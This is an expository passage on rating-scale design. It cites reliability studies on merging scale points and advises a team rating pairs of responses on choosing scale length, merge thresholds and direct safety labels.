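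In *Is less more?*, Cook, Cella and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of merging points on a scale. They used 434 people's answers, from 0 to 10, to seven questions about how much pain interfered with their lives. The group included people with cancer, multiple sclerosis or an amputation. The researchers merged neighboring points step by step, usually those with the fewest answers, and recalculated the reliability of the total score each time.

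| Points after merging | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 5 to 11 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.38 |

Five points were almost as reliable as eleven. Reliability collapsed at two points, probably more because of the threshold than because of a general weakness in two-point scales. The researchers counted 0 to 4 as one answer and 5 to 10 as the other, but most answers were low, so many people would have fallen on the same side for every question. A threshold nearer the middle of the answers might have been much more reliable.

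Cook and colleagues point out that everyone saw an eleven-point scale, so the study can't show how people would have answered a shorter one. Gries and colleagues summarize a study that compared versions of one questionnaire among 1,996 former hospital patients. The version with five answer options was more reliable than those with two or three.

Collecting fine-grained ratings and merging them later is usually safer, because a team can turn seven points into five but can't recover a distinction that raters never recorded. The food team's definitions make merging easy, since "slightly better" and "better" on the longer scale together cover exactly what "slightly better" covers on the shorter one. Some large surveys always do this. According to Hays, the 0-to-10 ratings in the CAHPS patient surveys carry only about three levels of information, and analysts merge the points after collecting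 the answers.

Merging needs care, though. *Measuring Health-Related Quality of Life in Strabismus* merged "rarely" with "sometimes", but other thresholds were still out of order, so it had to merge again. In the depression study, merging put the thresholds in order but did not significantly improve the model's fit. A team that picks the best of several merges will also overestimate its benefit if it measures that benefit on the same labels it used to choose. The food team could avoid this by choosing a merge using 100 of its pairs and checking it on the other 100.

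Starting with a long scale is a mistake when the length itself causes problems. Merging points later can't bring back volunteers who stopped answering or recover the hours raters spent choosing between points, and it removes only the confusion between the merged points. It also can't turn every five-point comparison into a binary one, because "about the same" doesn't favor either response. A team that may need a winner for every pair should leave out the middle point or ask a follow-up question when raters choose it.

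Merging scale points also doesn't always put the threshold where a decision needs it. The food team may need to know whether an answer is safe to publish, but an answer rated 3 on a five-point helpfulness scale could be either safe or unsafe. Asking raters directly whether the answer is safe gives a coarser label, but it gives the team the information it needs.
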